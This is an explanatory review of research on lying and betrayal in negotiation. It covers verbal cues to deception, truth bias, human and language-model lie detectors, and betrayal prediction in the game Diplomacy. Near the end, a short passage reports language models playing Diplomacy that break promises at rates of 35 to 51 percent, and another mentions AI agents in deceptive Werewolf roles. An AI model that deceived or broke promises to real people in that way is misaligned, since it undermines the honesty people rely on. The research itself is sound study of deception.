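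The researchers also had 259 people negotiate with the agents to check whether the results might apply to people. People's impressions correlated at 0.54 with those of AI counterparts, so the two often reacted similarly. This supports the finding about impressions more than the findings about points.

### Talk and success in Diplomacy

Diplomacy players bargain with the same people turn after turn, so a damaged relationship can hurt them later in the game. In *It Takes Two to Negotiate*, Jaidka, Ahuja and Ng (2023) labelled strategies in more than 10,000 messages from the University of Maryland's games. The labels covered discussing moves by the speaker, the recipient or another player, giving reasons, and being friendly.

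When Jaidka and colleagues accounted for the other strategies, they found that recipients were less likely to believe friendly messages and messages about the sender's own plans. They suggest that such messages give the recipient little useful information. Another possibility is that players were friendlier when they needed to repair a relationship already in trouble. The labels were little help in predicting which individual messages recipients would doubt. Annotators had also labelled only messages that senders meant as true, so the program that extended the labels to the rest of the games had no lies in its training data.

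Jaidka and colleagues then tried to predict which of two players in a conversation would finish with the higher score. A model that used both the players' negotiating strategies and their place in the network of conversations was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A model that used only the network was right 64% of the time, and one that used only strategies did worse. Being at the centre of many conversations may help a player win, but players who are doing well also attract more conversation partners.

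Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in 4,000 Diplomacy games between people. Players who used any of the eight, including apologies, tended to gain more supply centres that game year, with correlations from 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts to 0.24 for discussing moves.

Much of this reflected how much the players talked, since those who wrote more also used more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues controlled for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts or information about other players were associated with slightly smaller gains.

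They also compared each game's eventual winner with a randomly chosen loser when both held the same number of supply centres. Winners used the tactics more often, and the difference was clearest at five or six centres, at about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that winners talked more only because they were already ahead. It is still possible, because five centres surrounded by enemies are worth less than five with friendly neighbours.

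Li and colleagues argue that discussing specific moves predicts success because such messages are hard to fake and show a willingness to cooperate. However, a player can describe a detailed plan without intending to follow it, and the label for these messages covers both sincere and false plans. A player can use any of the eight tactics honestly or deceptively. The results therefore suggest that successful players coordinate with others, but not that they keep their promises.

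The researchers also gave three fairly small language models 1,000 situations from the human games and asked each to write the next message. The models used personal thoughts and reassurance less than people did, and hedged and joked less. Training them on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players gained supply centres made their style more human. But personal thoughts and reassurance were among the tactics associated with smaller gains after controlling for message length, so imitating people more closely may not make a model a better player. Li and colleagues did not test this by having the models play full games.

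## Verbal cues to lying and people's bias towards belief

A Diplomacy player who discusses detailed moves may not intend to make them. Psychologists have spent decades looking for verbal cues to lying, which are features of language, such as vagueness, that are more common in lies than in truths. Some researchers have searched for cues in Diplomacy messages, but most of the evidence comes from hotel reviews, interviews and accounts of past events.

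### Why lies might sound different

Researchers have offered several reasons to expect cues:

- **Mental effort:** A liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch whether the listener believes it. The result may be shorter, simpler or contradictory.
- **Emotion:** Guilt or fear of being caught may come out as negative words.
- **Distancing:** A liar may avoid responsibility for a false story, for example by saying "I" less often.
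- **Less detail:** Someone who did not live through an event has no memories to draw on, and may avoid details that could expose the lie.

*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) describes how theories of deception detection developed. Paul Ekman's 1969 account held that strong feelings leak through the face and behaviour when the stakes are high. A 1981 theory added arousal, mental effort and liars' attempts to control their behaviour. Both relied heavily on what an observer can see, so they offer little help with a written message. More recent approaches concentrate on words. The verifiability approach, for example, predicts that honest people will volunteer details someone could check, while liars will offer details nobody could.

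In bargaining, there may be few words to analyse. The bicycle seller can claim a minimum of $85 in one sentence, which sounds the same whether or not it is true. A claim about a rival buyer gives a listener more to examine. An honest seller could say that the dealer on the high street offered $60 on Tuesday, whereas a liar might mention only an unnamed man who phoned. But honest negotiators have good reasons to withhold a rival's name or offer, so a lack of detail is weaker evidence of lying in bargaining than in an insurance claim.

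### How strong the cues are

*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 paper by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies and found most cues weak and unreliable. Markowitz and Levine report that researchers largely abandoned the 1981 theory afterwards. Deception researchers now regard detail as the best-supported cue, with honest accounts tending to contain more of it.

A faint cue can be real and still be of little use. Researchers often express its strength as Hedges' *g*, the gap between the average lie and the average truth, measured in standard deviations. If lies and truths are equally common, and a judge draws the line halfway between the two averages, then

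accuracy = Φ(*g* / 2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A cue with no strength gives 50%. To reach 70%, a single cue would need a *g* of about 1.05, which means that the average lie and the average truth would have to differ by a full standard deviation.

Few verbal cues distinguish lies from truths well. In 2015, Valerie Hauch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of cues counted by computer, typically by comparing a text with lists of words that express, say, emotion or uncertainty. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) gives an effect size (*g*) of 0.26 for single cues measured this way, equivalent to 55.2% accuracy, and 0.49, or 59.7%, for the presence of checkable details.

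Combining cues works better than relying on one. In theory, the known cues together could give an accuracy of about 68%. Trained people who score transcripts against a checklist reach about 70%. Interviewers can also raise accuracy from 56% in an ordinary interview to about 71% by making lying harder, for instance by giving the speaker more to think about.

Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 computer models tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% when half of the statements were lies. Because such different methods all reach between 70% and 75%, they suspect there is a limit to how accurately anyone can detect lies from words alone under current research practices.

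The datasets are a reason to treat that average with caution. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, only 12% used statements that the researchers could fully verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 38%, the researchers told people to lie or be truthful but could not check what they wrote. About a quarter inferred deception from other evidence, including the impressions of human raters. The most common task, in 42% of reports, was writing fake reviews. Only a minority of the research therefore concerns people who mix a few false claims into a mostly true account, as many negotiators do.

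The average is also based on an even mix of lies and truths, but in most negotiations lies are the minority. When 90% of the statements belonged to one class, the models averaged 83.6% accuracy, below the 90% they would have scored by always choosing that class.

### Why people tend to believe

People who judge without special methods do much worse than 70%. A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and DePaulo, the standard source on this, found that they are usually not much better than chance. Experience does not help much, even for police officers who regularly question suspects.

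People also tend to believe what others tell them, which psychologists call truth bias. In Markowitz and Hancock's *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* (2024), people judged between 59% and 64% of messages to be true, and were right 50% to 53% of the time. Truth bias makes people better at recognising truths than lies, because someone who calls most statements true will be right about most of the true ones.

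The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains people's tendency to believe others with truth-default theory. According to the theory, most people lie only when the truth would keep them from reaching a goal, and a small number of prolific liars tell many of the lies. Listeners therefore believe what they hear without considering whether it might be false. They become suspicious when, for example, they notice a contradiction, someone else warns them, or the speaker seems to have a hidden motive.

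Believing people is a sensible policy when lies are rare. If 5% of statements are lies, a judge who is right 54% of the time would make about nine times as many mistakes as someone who believed everything. Doubt can also do harm. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false accusation hurts both the person accused and the accuser, who may have to answer for it.

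The argument for believing people by default is weaker in bargaining. A buyer knows that the seller gains from overstating the lowest price they would accept, and that kind of motive should make the buyer less trusting. Lies about limits are also common in some tasks. Even if believing by default leads to few mistakes, those mistakes can be serious, since a Diplomacy player who believes one false promise of support may lose the game.

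### Split or steal

Viewers of the British television show *Golden Balls* had good reason to doubt what contestants said. At the end of each episode, two contestants talked for about 20 seconds and then secretly chose to split or steal a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they shared it. If only one stole, that contestant took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Contestants nearly always said they would split, but 46% stole.

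In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025) had 615 people watch these conversations and predict what a contestant would do. They were right 53.5% of the time, while always predicting "split" would have been right about 54% of the time.

Truth bias does not explain this poor result. The viewers' mistakes imply that they predicted "steal" in roughly 43% of cases, close to the real rate, so they were suspicious often enough but of the wrong people. Telling them the answer after every guess did not improve their accuracy, and those who thought they had done well did no better than the others.

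A computer model did better. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy trained it on 302 contestants and tested it on another 128, and it was right 65.6% of the time. It used facial expressions, voice and wording, but also each contestant's age and gender and the size of the prize. Contestants above the median age were 30% less likely to steal than younger ones. Because age helps predict who will steal but is not a cue to lying, the score overstates how much the model could learn from the conversation.

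The label has a similar weakness, because it records only the final choice, so it cannot separate planned lies from sincere promises that contestants later broke.

Some verbal differences were still large. Contestants who made more explicit and unconditional promises to split were 43% less likely to steal. Those who used more positive words were 33% more likely to steal, the opposite of what the theory about negative emotion predicts. In an earlier study of the same show, Turmunkh and colleagues found more stealing among contestants whose false statements left room for a true interpretation. This fits the evidence on paltering, in which many people preferred misleading truths to outright lies.

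### Imposters and hidden roles

In the American television show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants all claimed to be the same person. The host read out facts about that person from a sworn statement. Four judges questioned the contestants and then each voted for the one they believed. The two imposters could lie, but the real person had to answer truthfully. All three shared $250 for every wrong vote, so even the honest contestant wanted the judges to fail.

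Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, transcribed 150 of these contests from the 1950s. Random guessing would identify the real person 33.3% of the time, and the judges were right about 41% of the time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 34.7% from the transcript when asked directly. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 32%.

Hazra and Majumder raised GPT-4's accuracy to 39.3% by dividing the task. The model first noted whether each answer contradicted the sworn statement and whether it seemed ambiguous, overconfident or only half true. It then used these notes to choose a contestant. Removing the notes on half-truths lowered accuracy the most, by about 7 percentage points.

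GPT-4 scored close to the judges even though it had only the text, while they could see and hear the contestants. But it was right in 59 contests, only nine more than the 50 expected from guessing, which could be luck. The researchers had also tried many versions of the method on the same contests, which makes a lucky score more likely.

The show also illustrates how a cue can reverse. In one contest, all four judges chose wrongly when an imposter gave long, detailed answers and the real contestant gave short, incomplete ones. Honest speakers usually give detail because they want to be believed, but the real contestant was paid for being doubted. Honest negotiators also have reason to be brief, because anything they reveal about their deadline or budget could be used against them.

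In 2016, Gîrlea and colleagues used psychological features of players' language to try to identify the deceptive roles in Werewolf. Since the labels mark players' roles and not individual lies, a program that succeeds may be detecting how werewolves behave rather than verbal cues to lying.

Lies can be labelled more precisely in Box of Lies, a game from an American late-night talk show, because anyone who can see the object being described can check the description. One player looks at an object hidden from the other and describes it truthfully or falsely, and the other guesses whether the description is true. Soldner and colleagues studied the players' language and visible behaviour in 2019, and Hazra and Majumder report that language was the weakest predictor of lying. However, the game is played for entertainment, and nobody loses a deal because of a false description.

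### Detectors in unfamiliar settings

A detector can score well on one dataset by learning patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the people who wrote fake hotel reviews had never visited the hotels, and so wrote about their holidays instead of the rooms. A model trained on those reviews might learn to treat the word "husband" as a sign of deception, which would be useless for judging whether a used-car seller is lying.

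Researchers can test for this by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another. In Loconte and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, expected accuracy was 76.4% for models tested on a different dataset and 81.1% for those tested on held-out parts of the same one. Both figures are adjusted for other differences between the studies, and both are higher than the overall average of 74.4%. Only about 24% of the models were tested on a different dataset.

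A loss of 5 points on a different dataset may understate the loss in a different setting, because two datasets, such as two collections of fake hotel reviews, could share most of their cues. *UNIDECOR* (2023) converted several deception datasets to a common format and found that detectors transferred poorly between them, particularly when the subject matter changed.

How researchers collect their data also affects the scores. After adjusting for other factors, Loconte and colleagues estimated an accuracy of 80.5% for online experiments and 62.0% for in-person ones. They suggest that accuracy is higher online because online studies produce more training examples. Whatever the reason, a score from an online writing task is a poor predictor of how well a detector would do in a face-to-face negotiation.

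### Language models as lie judges

A general-purpose language model might avoid the problem of transfer, since its training text covers nearly every setting in which people lie. But in Markowitz and Hancock's tests, early models classified between 67% and 99% of messages as true.

Models that reason before answering have sometimes been less biased towards belief. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. On average, reasoning models called 59% of the reviews truthful, compared with 71% for models that answered immediately. OpenAI's o3 reached 74.5% accuracy when the instructions mentioned that a review might be deceptive, and 67% when they did not. But when the instructions did not mention deception, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, compared with 60% for the company's non-reasoning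 model V3.

The same model can be biased towards belief in one setting and towards disbelief in another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. It did best when people talked about their feelings towards friends, with 57.7% accuracy, and judged 71.7% of those statements to be true. When the recordings showed people being questioned about cheating, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a Michigan State University summary, says that in one of the studies the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

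Such suspicion leads to many errors when most people are honest. On a set of interviews with a realistic proportion of liars, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9%, while people score over 70% on the same kind of interview. Gemini may have treated being questioned as a sign of guilt. A model that similarly treats bargaining as a sign of dishonesty could wrongly judge an honest seller to be lying.

Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested whether expert knowledge would help models detect lies. They gave four models access to the main papers behind seven theories of deception, one theory at a time, and had them judge 700 statements from five datasets. The models were right 54.5% of the time with a theory to consult and 54.6% without one.

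The theories changed how often the models judged statements to be true. With papers on the verifiability approach, they judged only 32.2% true, presumably because few statements contained checkable details. With papers on truth-default theory, they judged 88.1% true. Levine, who devised that theory, took no part in building the system or analysing its results.

| Source | Judge | Material | Accuracy | Judged true |
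|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markowitz and Hancock | people | messages | 50–53% | 59–64% |
| Barkett and colleagues | GPT-4.1, neutral instructions | hotel reviews | 54.5% | 94.5% |
| Barkett and colleagues | o3, neutral instructions | hotel reviews | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| Barkett and colleagues | o3, told of possible deception | hotel reviews | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| Markowitz and Levine, 2025 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | feelings about friends | 57.7% | 71.7% |
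| Markowitz and Levine, 2026 | four models, no theory | five datasets | 54.6% | 59.7% |
| Markowitz and Levine, 2026 | four models, with a theory | five datasets | 54.5% | 57.0% |

These scores are mostly far below the 74.4% average for specialised detectors. One likely reason is that the specialised models usually learned from labelled examples of the same kind of lie they were tested on. The 2026 study gave its language models theories but no such examples. In a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues, labelled examples improved language models' accuracy. Size alone has not helped so far. In Loconte and colleagues' meta-analysis, large language models were slightly less accurate than smaller models such as BERT.

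Stronger language models have appeared since most of these tests, and o3's results suggest that some of them may do better. But better reasoning cannot recover information that the text doesn't contain. If an honest seller and a dishonest one would both write "I can't go below $85", a judge needs other evidence, such as a record of the seller's earlier prices.

### How detectors affect their users

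A lie detector that is more accurate than people will help them only if they use its output well. In *How humans impair automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) collected 1,640 true and false answers about people's plans. A machine-learning model classified 69% of them correctly. When human judges saw the model's classifications and could overrule them, accuracy fell to chance. Letting the judges adjust the classifications only within set limits prevented this drop but did not improve accuracy. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias caused the drop, because the judges accepted answers that the model had correctly classified as false.

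A later experiment supports that explanation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Each statement came with a verdict from a fictitious AI system that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants gave their own verdicts on a 100-point scale from certain lie to certain truth. On average, they moved the system's "lie" verdicts 19 points towards truth, but its "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards a lie.

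With the accurate system's help, participants had a 76% chance of rating a randomly chosen truth as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, compared with 90% for the system alone. Participants also departed further from the system's verdicts when its stated confidence was higher. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who is mildly unsure will always be far from a verdict at either end of it. The scale would not explain why participants resisted verdicts of lying so much more than verdicts of truthfulness.

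The timing of advice also matters. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy flagged some *Golden Balls* contestants as very likely to steal or to split, and three-quarters of the flags were correct. Without seeing the flags, viewers correctly judged 40.7% of the contestants flagged as likely to steal. Seeing the flag before the conversation raised this to 60.9%, while seeing it afterwards raised it only to 46.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Viewers who had already formed an opinion mostly kept it. A warning halfway through a long negotiation might therefore help less than one at the start, although the detector would have less evidence at the start.

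Von Schenk and colleagues studied how lie detectors affect people's willingness to accuse others of lying. They collected 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans and trained a version of BERT that classified 66.9% correctly. Then 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned a bonus if they were correct. They knew that half of the statements in the collection were lies and that calling a statement a lie could cost its author money.

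| Situation | Share who accused the author |
|---|---|
| No detector | 19% |
| Everyone saw the verdict | 30% |
| Everyone saw the verdict, and it was "lie" | 40% |
| Judge paid for the verdict, and it was "lie" | 85% |

Without the detector, people made far fewer accusations than the number of lies would justify. They did not necessarily believe 81% of the statements, because some may have doubted an author but not wanted to take away the bonus. Their judgements were right 46% of the time.

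About a third of people offered the verdict for £0.05 asked for it. Accusations rose sharply when buyers received a verdict of "lie". A natural tendency to accuse does not alone explain this rise, because people who asked for the verdict but did not receive it accused only slightly more often than those who had not asked, and the difference was not statistically significant. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that blaming the machine may make accusations easier, though buyers also tended to think it was more accurate than they were.

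More accusations did not always lead to more accurate judgements. When everyone saw the verdict, accuracy rose to 56%. When people could choose whether to buy it, most didn't, and overall accuracy was therefore 51%, no better than chance.

The detector caught 81% of the lies but also wrongly flagged 47% of the truths. If 5% of statements were lies, only about one in 12 of its accusations would be correct. A negotiator who followed its accusations as readily as the people who paid for a verdict did would mostly accuse honest partners.

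## Signs of betrayal in the conversations of Diplomacy allies

The lie detectors in those experiments judged one statement at a time. Diplomacy allies may write to each other for months, so researchers can also look for changes in a conversation before one player attacks the other. Niculae and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind in 2015.

In one example, Germany proposed a joint campaign to Austria. Austria replied, "Sounds like a perfect plan!", promised to follow through and thanked Germany, then invaded German territory. The researchers wanted to know whether friendly messages like these contain clues that the victim missed.

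### Matching betrayals with lasting friendships

The study used 249 completed games from two online platforms, in which players exchanged about 145,000 messages. A season, which is half a game year, lasted nine days on average.

Niculae and colleagues identified friends and enemies from the players' orders. Supporting another player's unit was a friendly act, while invading that player's territory or supporting their enemy was a hostile one. The researchers ignored ambiguous moves. For example, allies sometimes send units into the same empty territory so that the units block each other and the territory stays empty.

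As well as lasting at least three seasons, a friendship had to include support from both players, with no more than five seasons between friendly acts. When two or more hostile acts ended it, whoever committed the first was the betrayer. An early draft by Niculae and colleagues includes this example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 seasons before the attack | The betrayer supports the victim's army in Vienna. |
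| 3 seasons before | The victim supports the betrayer's attack on Silesia, and the betrayer supports Vienna again. |
| 1 season before | The victim supports the betrayer's move into Tyrolia, which borders Vienna. |
| The attack | The betrayer attacks Vienna. |
| 1 season after | The victim attacks the betrayer in Warsaw. |

New friendships were more likely to break than old ones, with a 35% chance after two seasons and 23% after ten or more. A program could therefore have predicted some betrayals from the age of the friendship alone. To prevent this, the researchers paired each of 250 betrayals with a friendship of similar length, at a similar point in a game, that never ended in betrayal. They analysed only messages sent before the last friendly act. This left 9,660 messages, about 7% of the total, according to slides from a talk by Niculae and colleagues on the study.

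The researchers did not match the pairs on the players' strength or map positions. A player with a weak neighbour has more reason to attack and may also write more cheerfully, so some differences in language could reflect the state of the game.

### Imbalances between allies

Earlier research had found that stable marriages and effective programming pairs tend to be balanced, so Niculae and colleagues compared how the two allies wrote, using word lists and programs that score sentiment and politeness. The table shows the main differences in friendships that ended in betrayal.

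| Measure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of messages | one ally sent more (the paper does not specify which) | below 0.001 |
| Share of positive sentences | higher for the betrayer | 0.008 |
| Planning words, such as "next" and "thereafter" | more from the victim | 0.03 |
| Politeness of requests | slightly higher for the betrayer | 0.09 |

The researchers suggested that betrayers might be overcompensating for what they were about to do. Betrayers might also plan less because they know the alliance will not last.

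These imbalances disappeared in the lasting friendships, but that is weak evidence that those friendships were balanced. Neither player was a betrayer, so the researchers assigned the two roles arbitrarily. Even if one ally in every pair was much more positive than the other, the differences would tend to cancel out on average. Betrayers were also more positive than players in lasting friendships (p = 0.001), which is a more informative comparison.

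*Curse your sudden but inevitable betrayal!*, the researchers' web page about the study, reports that betrayers and victims wrote alike when the break was four or more seasons away. Just before the break, betrayers became more positive and victims planned more. Betrayers had been more polite than their victims but became the less polite of the two right before attacking. At that point the politer ally was more likely to be the victim, although *New York* magazine's headline about the study warned readers to be wary of overly polite people.

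Niculae and colleagues offered two explanations for the pattern in politeness. Betrayers who plan ahead may use politeness to deceive. Alternatively, a victim's rude requests may make the alliance less valuable and so hasten the attack. In the second case, the betrayer may have had nothing to hide when writing the polite messages.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The study measured about 16 features of language, so on average about one would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 even if none were related to betrayal. The simplest correction for that many tests lowers the threshold to about 0.003. Of the four imbalances in the table, only the number of messages would pass. The difference in politeness was not significant even before correction, although the web page describes betrayers as "much more positive and polite".

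### Predicting whether and when

Niculae and colleagues next tested whether a simple statistical model could use these features to predict betrayals. In the first task, the model had to judge from one season of messages whether a friendship would end in betrayal. In the second, it had to distinguish the season just before the last friendly act from earlier seasons, using only friendships that had lasted at least four seasons and ended in betrayal.

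| | Will there be a betrayal? | Is it imminent? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of seasons where the answer is yes | 48% | 14% |
| Model's score | 57% accuracy | F1 of 0.31 |
| Score without reading any messages | 52%, by always answering no | F1 of 0.25, by always answering yes |
| Matthews correlation | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformative predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Both results were significantly better than chance, but the improvements were small. In the first task, the model classified about 70 more of the 1,375 seasons correctly than it would have by always predicting a lasting friendship.

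The scores in the second task are roughly what a model would get if it identified half of the final seasons and 22% of its warnings were correct. Random warnings would be correct 14% of the time. Niculae and colleagues reported that 39% of the false alarms came within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some may have been early warnings. They did not report what share of all earlier seasons fell that close to the end, which makes the 39% hard to interpret.

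Even these modest scores may be too high. The researchers split the games into five parts and repeatedly trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, so it was never tested on games it had just trained on. However, they tried many settings and reported the best score from those same tests, which favours settings that happened to suit these particular games. Testing the chosen settings on games set aside from the start would have given a fairer estimate.

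The features the model relied on do not always fit the researchers' account. In the first task, the model used only the betrayer's messages. Positive sentences and longer messages pointed to betrayal, while planning words and connecting words, such as "thus" and "rather", pointed to a lasting friendship. In the second task, connecting words from the victim pointed to an imminent attack, while the same words from the betrayer pointed away from one. Yet Niculae and colleagues concluded that victims become "less eloquent than betrayers" as the break approaches, the opposite of what those results imply.

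### The comparison with expert players

Niculae and colleagues claimed that their model predicted betrayal better than the players did. Their slides report 52% accuracy for the players in the first task and an F1 of zero in the second. Science News' *A few key signs betray betrayal* also compared the model's 57% favourably with the human players, "who never saw it coming".

Nobody asked the players to predict anything. Their scores follow from how the researchers chose the cases, and the paper acknowledges that players perform at chance "by virtue of how the dataset is constructed". A betrayal entered the data only if the victim had kept cooperating until shortly before the attack. If allies plan 100 attacks, and the intended victims foresee 60 of them and protect themselves, only the other 40 can count as betrayals. The players then score zero on those 40, despite having foreseen most of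 the attacks.

If Germany attacks first because it correctly suspects Austria of planning a betrayal, the rule could even label Germany the betrayer and Austria the victim. If Germany instead moves armies to the border and Austria gives up its plan, the rule may count the friendship as lasting.

Continued cooperation is also an imperfect sign of trust, because a player with no better ally may support someone they suspect. The study therefore provides some evidence that the messages contained a weak signal of betrayal, but no evidence that the model detected it better than people did.

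*Conversations Gone Awry* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a later study on Wikipedia, did measure human predictions. The study used 1,270 discussions between editors that began politely, paired so that both came from the same page but only one ended in a personal attack. Volunteers read the first comment and reply from each discussion in a pair and picked the one they thought would turn hostile, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a sample of 100 pairs, the majority vote of three volunteers was right 72% of the time. On the full set, a model that used politeness and types of opening remark was right 61.6% of the time, and the best model was right 64.9% of the time.

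Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil was the senior researcher on that project and also worked on the Diplomacy study. The Wikipedia result shows how a fair comparison could work. Outsiders would read messages from betrayals and matched friendships and guess which was which. The result does not show that people would do better in Diplomacy, where betrayers try to hide their intentions.

Niculae and colleagues answered the objection that 57% is a poor score by arguing that a highly accurate method would give people a reliable way to avoid betrayal, so betrayals would be unlikely to exist. This is a good reason to expect any obvious warning sign to be weak, because players would learn to spot it and betrayers would learn to hide it. It is not evidence that the signs in this study are real, since a game with no warning signs would also produce low scores. The argument is also less convincing for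 patterns that only a computer would notice, because players would have no reason to hide them.

### Later evidence

No direct replication on new Diplomacy games appears to have been published. The closest test is in *It Takes Two to Lie*, by Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), who collected the University of Maryland games. They criticised the earlier study for having no access to what players were thinking, and asked players to mark their own lies and report afterwards who had betrayed whom.

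Peskov and colleagues applied the 2015 word lists to the marked lies. Truthful messages contained more expansion words, such as "additionally". This fits the earlier results, in which betrayers' use of such words was associated with a lasting friendship or a more distant break. Lies contained more subjective language and more premises, which are reasons given for a claim. Niculae and colleagues had found no significant overall difference in subjective language. In their second task, greater use of it by the betrayer suggested that an attack was not imminent. The comparison is loose because a player can betray an ally without lying. The word lists also do not measure sentiment or politeness, so the test provides little evidence about the best-known imbalances.

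Evidence on politeness from other games is mixed:

- **People playing Mafia:** In *Information is power*, a student project, the researchers analysed nearly 100,000 messages from online games. Players with the deceptive role were more polite, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰⁸, but the difference was barely visible on a graph. With so many messages, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.
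- **AI agents playing Werewolf:** Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, reworded agents' messages to change their politeness while keeping their content, then replayed the games. Across 4,335 replays, this did not affect how much other agents trusted the speaker. In the original games, 88% of remarks that might offend someone were blunt, regardless of the speaker's role.

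Roles in these games are fixed from the start, so neither project could test whether politeness changes before an alliance breaks.

In the Wikipedia discussions, greetings and thanks were more common in conversations that stayed civil, while direct questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common in those that ended in a personal attack. Friendly language was thus a good sign on Wikipedia, but positive language from an ally was a warning sign in Diplomacy. One likely reason is that a Diplomacy player gains by concealing a planned attack, while an editor who loses their temper probably had no plan to conceal. A detector trained on one kind of breakdown could misclassify conversations of the other kind.

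In other research on Diplomacy, Jaidka and colleagues studied which messages recipients doubted, not which alliances ended. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests language models as players and defines a "betrayal" as a broken promise. Average rates ranged from 35.2% to 51.2% depending on the model, but they cannot be compared with the 2015 results because a player can break a promise without attacking a friend. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared players' promises with their orders. They note that betrayers often prepare an attack on the board while hiding their goals behind messages that may not be outright lies. Those preparations may be a better sign of betrayal than the tone of the messages.

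A larger replication should be possible, because the collection that Li and colleagues used to study negotiation tactics contains about 4,000 games between people, 16 times as many as the 2015 study had. The original data would be less useful for testing newer methods, because Niculae, Kumar and colleagues withheld the full messages to protect players' privacy. Their *Diplomacy Betrayal Dataset* (2016) contains only measurements and shuffled lists of words. Other researchers can recheck the statistics but cannot have people or a modern language model read the original conversations.

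## Lies marked by their senders in Diplomacy, and who caught them

Peskov and colleagues could publish whole conversations because their players agreed to let them release anonymised messages. In the 12 games they collected, players wrote to each other through a bot on Discord, a chat app, and the bot delivered a message only after its sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it. Players entered their moves on Backstabbr, a website that runs the game, and the bot copied the board state from it. Because senders marked messages before delivery, a sincere promise stays marked as truthful even if the sender later breaks it.

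In one conversation, Italy told Germany that a liar would have smiled and said "that sounds great", but that Italy was being honest because "I sincerely thought of us as partners". Italy marked this message as a lie. Germany marked it as true but attacked Italy soon afterwards. A recipient's mark shows only whether they believed the message, so a player who marks it as true may still not want the alliance.

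### Players and payments

The researchers recruited highly ranked players, community leaders and committed beginners, and invited the good ones back for more games. The average player was a man between 20 and 35 who had played more than 50 games and considered himself better than average at lying.

Each player earned at least $40 for finishing a game, which could take a month. The winner received $24, or the surviving players shared it if they agreed to a draw. Another $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender had marked as lies and the recipient had believed.

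The $10 prize may have encouraged players to lie more than usual. It also gave them a reason to mark honest messages as lies, since recipients would probably believe those. Peskov and colleagues kept the prize small for this reason and monitored the games as they happened. They considered it abuse if a player marked more than about 20% of messages as lies, and found nobody who did. That check would not have caught a player who marked a few borderline messages to win the prize.

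Recipients earned nothing extra for spotting lies, beyond the advantage in the game. Someone who clicked "true" out of habit lost no money, so the marks may understate how suspicious recipients were. But the bot's constant questions may have made them more suspicious than in an ordinary game. Recipients also left some messages unmarked, including the last one in the sample conversation on the University of Maryland's page for the dataset.

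In the game the researchers describe in most detail, Italy won the prize for lying. Italy blamed an early silence on a rough day at work and assured Turkey it would not attack, which Turkey believed. It later persuaded England to betray Germany, a long-standing ally, and then attacked England. When the remaining players united against Italy, it told each of them it would accept a draw. They believed this despite Italy's record, and Italy attacked again. Senders marked 8% of the messages in this game as lies. Recipients suspected only 3%, and few of those were lies.

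### Four outcomes

Across all 12 games, senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. *Should I Trust You?* sorted these lies by keyword and classed 286 as deceptive moves (such as a false promise to support an army), 28 as feigned trust or loyalty, and 27 as false excuses. More than half, 459 messages, were classed as "other", so the sorting shows little about the content of most of the lies.

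Each message that both players marked has one of four outcomes. The examples below paraphrase messages that Peskov and colleagues published, and the counts come from the two games they set aside for testing. Two counts are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

| Outcome | Example | Messages in the test games |
|---|---|---|
| Believed truth | A player sends greetings and suggests that the two countries could probably agree on some cooperation. | about 2,144 |
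| Disbelieved truth | A player promises to write to nobody else until the two of them have a plan. | about 124 |
| Believed lie | A player thanks a "terrific ally" for helping more than necessary and says the alliance feels lasting. | 165 |
| Caught lie | A player claims to have sincerely wanted a deal last turn, but to have taken the other's silence as a bad sign. | 42 |

The researchers called disbelieved truths "Cassandra" messages, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Recipients disbelieved about three true messages for every lie they caught.

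### How many lies recipients caught

In Peskov and colleagues' test games, recipients caught 42 of the 207 lies, or 20%. This contradicts their statement that humans spot 88.3% of lies.

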